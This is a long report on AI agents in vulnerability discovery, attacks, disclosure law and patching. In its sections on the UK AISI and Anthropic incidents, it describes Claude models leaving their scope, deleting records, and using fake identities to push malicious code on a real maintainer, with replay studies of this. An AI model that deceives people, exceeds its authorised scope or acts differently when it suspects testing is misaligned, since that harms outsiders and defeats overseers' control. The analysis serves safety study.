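A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw that fits its published rules, usually with more money for severe flaws. The door company might invite the public to test its website and badge readers but exclude its customers' offices, because only the customers can give permission for those. Similarly, a cloud customer can let someone attack its own machines but can't give permission to attack those of the provider's other customers.

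Permission hardly matters when the code is on the searcher's own computer. Open-source licences let anyone download, read and run the program, so Otto needed nobody's consent, and an attacker wouldn't either. Asking about permission therefore does little to stop harmful research at this stage, where agents have reduced the effort most. A tool's purpose doesn't separate bug hunting from attack either, since anyone can use a published testing tool such as ARTEX on a system without its owner's consent.

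### Scope

Scope is the list of what a permission covers. If a company hires a tester to attack its website and the tester moves on to its payroll system, the tester has left the scope.

Leaving the scope is not always a crime. SC Magazine reported that the US Justice Department, with narrow exceptions, would not charge people with exceeding their authorised access merely for breaching conditions set by a contract or policy. Comments accompanying the policy also emphasise technical barriers, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. Getting round a login is therefore more serious than ignoring a website's terms of use.

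Human testers also use common sense to fill gaps in a written scope, which agents don't always do. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the instructions listed the systems in scope.

In one of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A human tester would probably have called the client first. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear written scope might have prevented the damage.

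### Intent

Most people would say the manufacturer's employee and the burglar differ in intent, but nobody can observe intent while the work is going on, and a burglar can claim to be a researcher. Companies that sell access to AI models face this problem daily. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals with legitimate purposes, but identity checks can only establish who a customer is, not what they will do with the results.

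Good intentions also don't prevent harm. Suppose someone notices that a hospital's server looks out of date and sets an agent to probe it, hoping to warn the hospital. The agent might crash the server or copy patients' records into its notes. The hospital's security staff wouldn't know the motive, so they would have to treat the probe as an intrusion. An agent can also repeat the mistake on thousands of servers before the first owner complains.

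### What happens to the finding

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer or vendor privately and publishes later. Anthropic says the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it before the flaw becomes public. Once a flaw is confirmed, Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists before it contacts the maintainer.

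The 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw is a compromise. If finders published at once, burglars would learn about the expired badges on the same day as the door company. If finders waited indefinitely, a vendor could ignore the problem, and customers would never know they were at risk. The 90 days are customary, and finders can agree to wait longer.

Reporting a vulnerability responsibly doesn't excuse everything the finder did beforehand. Someone who breaks into a door company's storage and copies every badge record has still taken the records, even if they report the flaw the next morning.

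Selling a zero-day to a government leaves every user exposed, because the vendor doesn't learn of the flaw. This is true even if the seller found it on a private computer without breaking any rule and sincerely believes that the police will use it only against dangerous criminals. Since 2017, the US government has had a public process for deciding whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work, but agreements with a seller can restrict that choice.

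Such a sale looks like research when judged by permission, but much more like attack when judged by what happened to the finding. The case for secrecy also weakens as agents improve, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw. Big Sleep and Google's fuzzer, for example, found some of the same bugs.

### Good-faith research in US and Belgian law

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under it (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*).

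According to Legal News, the department's full definition requires a person to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and to do so in a way designed to avoid any harm. The person must also use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. A good enough record on intent, care and use of the finding can thus make up for missing permission. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) explains that prosecutors should decline a case even if the research technically broke the law.

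The person who probed the hospital's server might therefore escape federal charges. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) notes that the evidence must show both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the person intended it to be. Someone who ran one careful test and stopped would have a fair chance, but it would be hard to argue that a search was designed to avoid harm if an agent was left running overnight with no limits and nobody watching.

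The protection is also limited because it is an instruction to federal prosecutors and doesn't change the law. The hospital could still sue, a risk Wilson Sonsini warned researchers about. Jenner & Block was unsure how much the department's handling of cases would change.

Belgian law has protected this kind of research since 2023, even if the system's owner hasn't agreed to it. Researchers must not intend to harm or defraud anyone, and may do only what is necessary to show that the flaw exists. They must report it promptly to the owner and to the national cybersecurity centre, and need the centre's agreement before they publish. This gives them more certainty than the American policy but less freedom to publish. The law can't prevent a prosecution abroad, which is a concern because a Belgian company's data may be on a server in another country.

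Both sets of rules assume that a person decides where to search, but in July 2026 an AI agent decided this itself during a government test.

### Claude Mythos 5 targets a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked seven models to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a staff review of all 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

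In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and examined it in a sealed-off environment, and a maintainer refused to approve it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the attempts from succeeding.

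The models could reach the internet without escaping because the institute had deliberately given them access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake, so even an explicit written limit did not reliably stop it. Some agents also left their scope in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not explain every case.

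### What the October investigations found

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and had never before seen a model use this kind of deception against real people.

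Anthropic compared the case with one of its own four incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic considered the deception worse in the new case but the breach of scope slightly less serious, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions had made success nearly impossible.

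Both organisations replayed the run in simulation to see what would have stopped the model. When Anthropic restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the record showed that the developers were real.

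In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), working for the institute, restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead, it attacked every time, even with all 16 pieces. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack was much more effective, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

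These results suggest that plainly prohibiting an attack works better than giving the model information from which it should infer that the attack is wrong, and that any warning works better before an attack has begun. They also give reason to distrust an agent's stated intent. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as part of the simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its reasons invalid. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured continuing the attack. Anthropic had made a related mistake in July, when it said its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later regretted making such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

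Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Newer Claude models did so less often.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

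According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. The institute is less sure, because the newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were being tested, and might act differently when they don't. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

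The low scores can also mislead because the models held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore hold back less where an attack is easier.

### Who is responsible when an agent exceeds its permission

The institute had the right to attack its own simulated network, but only the open-source project's maintainers could have authorised an attack on the project. An operator can't authorise an agent to do what the operator has no right to do itself. Similarly, if a penetration tester hired by one company breaks into the building next door, that company's permission is no defence.

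It is harder to say who should be held responsible for what the agent did. The Record noted that this incident and similar ones had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Offences under hacking laws such as the CFAA generally require that a person gained access deliberately. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and neither the institute nor Anthropic meant to attack the project. A civil court would more likely ask whether they had taken reasonable care.

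In its report, the institute said that open internet access and disabled safeguards were common practice in such tests. But it also admitted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

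Anthropic could reply that the tester chose to run without its safeguards and that, as Bot Mutiny reports, the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Anthropic also wrote, in its account of the four earlier incidents, that Claude should behave properly even when other protections fail, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious problems. A developer that knows of a dangerous tendency and doesn't tell testers should bear more of the blame than one that could not have known.

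It still seems right to start with the operator, because it can limit the damage whatever the model is like. A tester who can't predict an agent's behaviour can still disconnect it from the outside world. The institute now grants internet access only when there is a positive reason to, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. According to Bot Mutiny, it has also committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls. A company that hires out agents for penetration tests could follow the same rule and state in its contracts who pays if an agent exceeds its scope. The maintainers of the open-source project had no contract with anyone and had to deal with the malicious code themselves.

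## What has been documented about use by attackers

Since November 2025, AI developers, security companies and the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) have described a growing number of cases in which criminals and intelligence services used AI to try to break into other people's systems. These attempts were deliberate, whereas nobody at the UK AI Security Institute wanted its agents to attack a real project.

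Headlines about these cases often mix up three claims about how attackers use AI. The first, which has the least evidence, is that they use it to find new vulnerabilities before the vendor knows about them. The second is that they use it to exploit publicly known vulnerabilities in systems that haven't been patched. The third is that they use it to run intrusions that depend mostly on stolen credentials and weak settings.

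### One criminal zero-day

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published the clearest case involving a new vulnerability. Some prominent criminals had teamed up to break into many organisations at once, and Google found that one of their exploits targeted a zero-day in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. The vulnerability was the hard-coded exception to two-factor authentication in the program's login system. The exploit could skip the second factor, but the criminals still needed a valid username and password. Google told the vendor, and believes it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

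Google inferred from the style of the exploit code that the attackers had used AI. The code had many explanatory comments, detailed help menus, an invented severity score and neat, textbook-style formatting. Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used a model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

These clues are much stronger evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that AI found the flaw. A criminal who had noticed the exception by reading the code could have asked a chatbot to write the exploit, and the result would have looked the same. Google also pointed out that models are good at spotting this type of flaw, but so are human experts. The case therefore shows fairly convincingly that criminals had an AI-written exploit for a zero-day. AI could plausibly have found the flaw too, but the published evidence doesn't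 establish whether it did.

### State-linked research into routers

In the same report, Google described vulnerability research by groups linked to China and North Korea. A group it calls UNC2814 used Gemini to look for flaws in TP-Link router firmware and in software for the Odette File Transfer Protocol, a standard that companies use to exchange business files. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities from a Chinese bug bounty platform so that it would analyze code more like an experienced reviewer.

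UNC2814 almost certainly used AI, because Google runs Gemini and could see the requests. But Google's account includes no flaw that the group found this way. Agents often struggle with firmware (they had a 5.3% success rate in ReproBench), so an attempt is weak evidence that the group found a flaw. A state-backed group has some advantages over the agents in that test, since it can buy the routers and have specialists take over when an agent gets stuck.

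Attackers seem to be using more zero-days. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). AI may well have contributed, but these figures don't show how attackers found the flaws. August could also have been an unusual month, or investigators may have become better at noticing zero-days.

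### Turning patches into attacks

Known vulnerabilities are an easier target for a model because comparing the code before and after a vendor's patch gives a good idea of where the flaw was. Google believes attackers may find studying patches more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because they have only limited code to examine, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

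In the spring, Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse CVE entries for known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google believes the group could not practically have managed such a large stock of exploits without AI.

In November Google reported a system that had automated the whole process. Its investigators found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server the attackers had left open to the internet. It continually compared popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims, tools for guessing passwords, and a script that removed rival attackers' backdoors. The attackers appear from the data to have been mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

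Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish, although people had to build the system and set it up. The evidence that AI was used is much stronger than in the May case because investigators could examine the attackers' own system. The damage it did is harder to judge. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Ordinary intrusion tools were also on the same server, so some of the stolen data may have come from attacks that didn't involve exploit_agent.

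The claim that the attackers spoke Russian is based on comments in the code. One comment in a configuration file is an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds rather like an AI coding assistant addressing its user. If so, the user probably wrote to it in Russian, which is evidence of their language but little evidence of where they lived or whom they worked for. Google did not name a group or a state.

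### Print servers and broken exploits

The evidence is weaker in another case from Google's November report. In late August, attackers used two zero-days in print management servers from PaperCut, an Australian software company. Four days after the flaws became public, a separate campaign began to exploit them and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors internet attack traffic, tracked this second campaign. The attackers behind it are believed to have built their exploits with language models.

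That is possible, because security researchers had used models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. But a skilled person could also write an exploit in four days. The timing fits both explanations, and investigators would need the attackers' code or their conversations with a model to tell which is correct. The attackers who used the flaws in August had not waited for a disclosure, and nothing in Riley's account suggests that AI found the flaws for them.

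Many exploits that people produce with AI don't work. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most failed, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated. Counting AI-written exploits would exaggerate the danger, although attackers need only one that works.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

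### From Anthropic's espionage case to a six-hour campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first well-known intrusion campaign run largely by AI. Two months earlier, it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations at the same time. Anthropic estimated that the agents carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the operation. Because the attackers were using its own service, Anthropic had better evidence than an investigator would normally get from a victim's network.

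In September 2026 Google described a smaller group doing something similar for money. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud environment and used it to run several agents. The attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and launch a mass campaign to steal credentials, using a coding chatbot, a simple request and a set of prepared instructions. The intrusion took place in the second quarter of the year, according to CyberInsider.

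Six hours is a short time for all of this, since it includes building the tools. But it is a poor measure of how much the attacker gained, because a campaign can try thousands of targets and collect very few useful passwords. The published summaries don't give a total.

### ARTEX

Most of the cases since then involve ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and several agents try to achieve it, working through stages from exploring the target to copying out its data. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with models from many companies. The developer, who released it in July 2026, said it was for authorised tests within a defined scope.

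The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November, warns that various attackers had been using the tool since at least August and had targeted banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and many others around the world. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied any responsibility for crimes that other people had committed with it. Copies of the tool remain in circulation.

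In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could see. This shows that the tool is popular, but the count doesn't measure how many groups use it for attacks. Legitimate testers use it too, one group can run several copies, and a search of the public internet misses copies on private networks.

The best-documented harm occurred in South Korea, where attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike linked the campaign to an attacker based in China. The FBI describes the motive as financial.

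In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX to discover vulnerabilities as well as to break in. If these were flaws in the institutions' own services, they may have been new in that nobody had reported them. But finding a flaw in one bank's neglected website is usually much easier than finding one in Firefox, which experts and fuzzers have searched for years. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. It also lists weak administrator passwords and leaked credentials among the ways in, so a typical ARTEX intrusion probably mixes software flaws with bad settings.

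### What the three-hour figure means

The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in less than three hours. Microsoft had reported the same figure in October for Storm-0940, a Chinese state-backed group active since 2021.

The three-hour figure describes the fast cases and leaves out attacks that never succeeded. Neither the FBI nor the press accounts of Microsoft's findings give an average. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Microsoft said that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", though the group gained lasting privileged access to many organisations' cloud environments. The figure therefore doesn't mean that any company would be compromised that quickly.

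Still, the figure comes from real organisations that had not agreed to a test, so it is more informative than the two to three minutes in the Zealot experiment.

### How many ConnectWise customers the attackers reached

Storm-0940's most serious known attack went through ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other organisations' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX to speed up the attack. The group first took control of the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications. ConnectWise's customers had already given these applications access to their Microsoft accounts, so the attackers could try to enter each customer's environment by posing as a trusted program.

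Accounts of the damage differ. The FBI wrote in November that the attack "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (a tenant is one customer's separate part of Microsoft's cloud). But Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft found attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft had seen signs of further activity, such as changes to accounts and permissions, in "multiple" customer environments.

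Both accounts give the figure 2,250, so the FBI probably took it from Microsoft. Microsoft's wording is more precise and should take priority. At 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, the attackers could have tried each of the 2,250 tenants once in less than a minute. The FBI may only have meant that the stolen identities gave the attackers a possible way in. Either way, 2,250 is the number of customers the attackers tried, and the number they entered isn't public.

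The attack was serious even if that number was small. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and took several cloud services offline, including the one that stores customers' backups. A week later it had only begun to restore the backup service. It found no sign that the attackers had damaged existing backups.

The security company Huntress reported in *AI, Scripts, Operator* that its data were consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove the attack, but it described what it saw as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can write and run scripts while a person decides what to do next. The rate of 2,900 attempts a minute is poor evidence of AI use by itself, since ordinary software could guess passwords that fast long before language models existed. Storm-0940 is known for trying common passwords on many accounts,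 so ARTEX seems to have sped up a method the group already used.

### Other tools and other targets

Google saw an intruder use CAIRN, an open-source framework similar to ARTEX, against an organisation in the US aerospace sector. A different attacker adapted PentAGI and used it from late August to early October to scan many organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Scanning comes before an attack, so this case doesn't show that the attacker broke into any of them. In both cases, the agents handled particular steps rather than the whole operation.

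Amazon found several China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more keys. Google knew of victims of this kind of theft who had received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day after attackers used their cloud accounts to run AI systems.

On 5 December the FBI published a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's name for AI in general.) The FBI called ARTEX one example of a broader shift, and said that attackers using AI had targeted critical organisations, including government bodies and the police, since at least October. It warned that agents quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. The path from the door company's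 test website to its badge records was similar. The notice did not repeat or correct the ConnectWise figure.

In its December notice, the FBI also gives better signs of an agent than speed alone. It looks for quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly discovered credentials. A simple script normally repeats fixed instructions, and a person who can adapt usually needs more time. Activity that is both fast and adaptive is therefore reasonable evidence of an agent, though a skilled programmer can write a script that handles common failures.

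### What Google's reports changed

As of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November it had found exploit_agent, and it wrote that this kind of activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

The two reports record what Google knew at each date, which may differ from what attackers could do. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left unprotected. The system could have been running before September, and a more careful group might have had a similar system even earlier. The two months between the reports therefore don't measure how quickly attackers improved.

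The November discovery greatly strengthened the claim about known vulnerabilities because it documented an automated way to turn a patch into an attack. It added much less to the claim about new ones, because exploit_agent identified which flaw a vendor had just fixed, although Google described it as automating "vulnerability discovery". The criminal case from May is still the only one here in which investigators tied AI to a specific zero-day exploit in a widely used product.

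### Companies that report attacks and sell protection

Companies with something to sell reported nearly all of these cases. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November findings together with a product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Huntress also sell security products. Anthropic's position is more mixed, because a report that spies have used Claude embarrasses the company but also advertises Claude's capabilities.

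The FBI has no product to sell, but its November notice relies heavily on published research, including for the three-hour figure. Its agreement with Microsoft on that figure is therefore probably not independent confirmation. The December notice draws more on the FBI's own investigations and on reports from victims.

The companies did publish facts that make their products seem less urgent. Microsoft said most of Storm-0940's attempts had failed, and Google said that some AI-generated exploits didn't work and that agents leave noisy traces that make detection easier. Outsiders can also check some of the consequences, such as the closure of ConnectWise's services. The companies are therefore unlikely to have invented the intrusions. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect how much credit they give AI and how often they call something the first of its kind.

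### The cases nobody sees

Google bases its reports on Mandiant's investigations, its tracking of known attackers and activity on its own platforms. It is therefore most likely to learn about victims who hire Mandiant, attackers who use Gemini, and attackers who make mistakes. The traces that agents leave don't guarantee detection. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives warned that attackers can blend in even though their tools are recognisable. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with an AI company, and exploit_agent used some models this way.

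The largest gap in the documentation is probably attackers' use of AI to find new vulnerabilities. If a spy agency used a model to find a flaw and its own specialists then wrote the exploit, the victim would see an attack like any other. The agency would also have good reason to use the exploit rarely, so that nobody noticed and fixed the flaw. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that AI-discovered zero-days are rare among attackers.

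Google's researchers told ITPro that one can assume all attackers now use AI in some capacity. If they are right, a company could describe almost any intrusion as AI-assisted, even if the attacker had only used a chatbot to translate an email. It would be more useful to measure whether the same attackers succeed more often, or against better-protected targets, than they did without AI. Microsoft may be able to do this for Storm-0940, which had been breaking into organisations for about five years before it adopted ARTEX.

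## Why repair is slower than discovery

A programmer could probably add the missing expiry check to the door program in ten minutes, but expired badges might still open doors for months because several other people have to act before the fix reaches a customer's building.

### From a finding to an installed fix

In Anthropic's search of open-source code, one of the outside security firms first confirms a candidate finding and writes a report. The report goes privately to the project's maintainer, who has to understand it, decide whether the flaw matters, write a patch and make sure the patch doesn't break anything else. The maintainer then publishes a release with the patch. Everyone who uses the software has to install that release, including companies that have built the software into their own products.

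Finding vulnerabilities takes far less effort with AI agents, but people still do most of the work that follows. Some maintainers, including curl's, choose to receive unchecked findings, which arrive sooner but which they then have to check themselves.

Installing a fix can be the slowest step, for applications as well as firmware. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites audits by the software company Black Duck in which applications contained 911 open-source components on average. About 90% of the audited codebases had components more than four years out of date.

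### Anthropic's patch counts in May and November

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic reports that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this average covers only flaws that had already been patched. Most of the 530 flaws were still open, so the average did not yet include the slowest repairs. For comparison, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google Project Zero figure of 52 days for vendors in 2021.

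Schneier called it weird that so few of the flaws had patches. Anthropic gave three reasons. Many reports were still within the customary 90 days before publication. Anthropic had probably missed some patches because maintainers hadn't announced them. And maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

The latest totals, from 2 November, cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 530 and 75. The table instead uses Anthropic's overall figures for May, preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list.

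| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The 90-day period no longer explains much of the delay. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so by November all of those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for these, about 60% of the flaws would still have been unpatched. Some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates, but even if a quarter were, nearly half of the distinct flaws would still have had no known patch.

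Some of the reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them, and most of the unchecked findings that curl received were not vulnerabilities. Unannounced fixes may also be missing from the count.

Even so, the shortage of time seems real. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports by November, so they had acknowledged at least 3,000 flaws for which Anthropic knew of no patch. Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster largely because these companies control the code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It did not say how many of the 2,100 patches were complete.

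Findings are also delayed before they reach a maintainer. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 findings had been sent to maintainers through them. Duplicates explain part of the gap, though Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. Anthropic also considers how many reports a maintainer already has when it decides whom to contact. The backlog is therefore larger than the number of unpatched reports.

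### False reports and useful ones at curl

Maintainers also lose time to reports of flaws that don't exist. In January 2026 Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty because people hoping for payment were sending many AI-written reports that were confident and detailed but false. Yet he has also credited AI tools with helping to fix more than 100 bugs in curl that had survived years of fuzzing, static analysis and human audits, according to Resilient Cyber.

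The same kind of technology can produce both useful findings and false reports because much depends on who checks its output. Joshua Rogers, a researcher who contributed many of the useful findings, searched curl with AI tools and used his own expertise to filter the results before sending any. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome". People who sent the false reports left the filtering to curl's maintainers.

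A bounty can reward this behaviour. Someone who sends 50 AI-written reports and gets one accepted may still make money, while the maintainers have to read all 50. Closing the bounty removed that incentive, but anyone could still report a real flaw. Better models have probably helped too, since Stenberg found by October that AI-assisted reports were usually accurate.

Reports still take time to read, even as they become more accurate. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes how QEMU, an open-source program that imitates other computers, has received many more reports since about March 2026. One person filed 120 apparently valid issues within a few minutes. False reports have become harder to recognise, so QEMU's developers worry that they will miss a real flaw if they dismiss a report too quickly. One report was nearly 4,000 words long, but Bennée still couldn't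 tell whether the problem was critical and expected that a specialist would have to decide.

QEMU used to receive security reports at an email address that one volunteer managed. In June it moved them to a confidential part of its bug tracker so that more volunteers could share the work. The disadvantage is that more people can now see unfixed flaws.

### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have tried doing more of this work before contacting maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

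A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the pilot. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand, spending about two days on each project, and worked out how to fix the confirmed flaws. Maintainers received the proposed fixes with the reports.

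By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release. Users who relied on official releases could not yet install the other 41.

The maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start. The checked reports made this much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, which handles network connections for Java programs, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

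Maintainers in the pilot fixed 56% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. The proposed fixes probably helped, but the two groups of projects were very different. All six MDASH projects already had support from a GitHub fund, whereas Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects, some of which may have had nobody available to respond. Microsoft also announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so it had a reason to present the pilot favourably.

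At two days per project, a team like Microsoft's would need more than five years of working days to apply the approach once to each of 680 projects.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

In the pilot, Microsoft's researchers worked out the fixes, but an AI agent can write a patch in minutes. If its patches were reliable, much of the delay might disappear.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from a study known as FLAWED, published in August 2026 and revised in October. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how researchers at the password manager company gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. The developers' own fix for each vulnerability had required changes in several places.

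The flaws had become public between late March and mid-May. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author of the original paper, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team chose recent flaws so that the models could not rely on memorized fixes.

The researchers tried nine sets of instructions in three working arrangements, 20 times each. This gave 540 patches per model for each flaw, or 6,480 in total. Some of the instructions deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, as a real bug report might. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the developers' fix. The rest fell into three groups:

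- 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other problems.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else about how the program behaved.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

In the door program, a patch in the last group might reject only the expired badge mentioned in the bug report. A patch in the middle group might reject every expired badge but also lock out staff whose badges have no expiry date. About 4.5% of the patches introduced a new vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror*, so most of the failures left the old flaw open.

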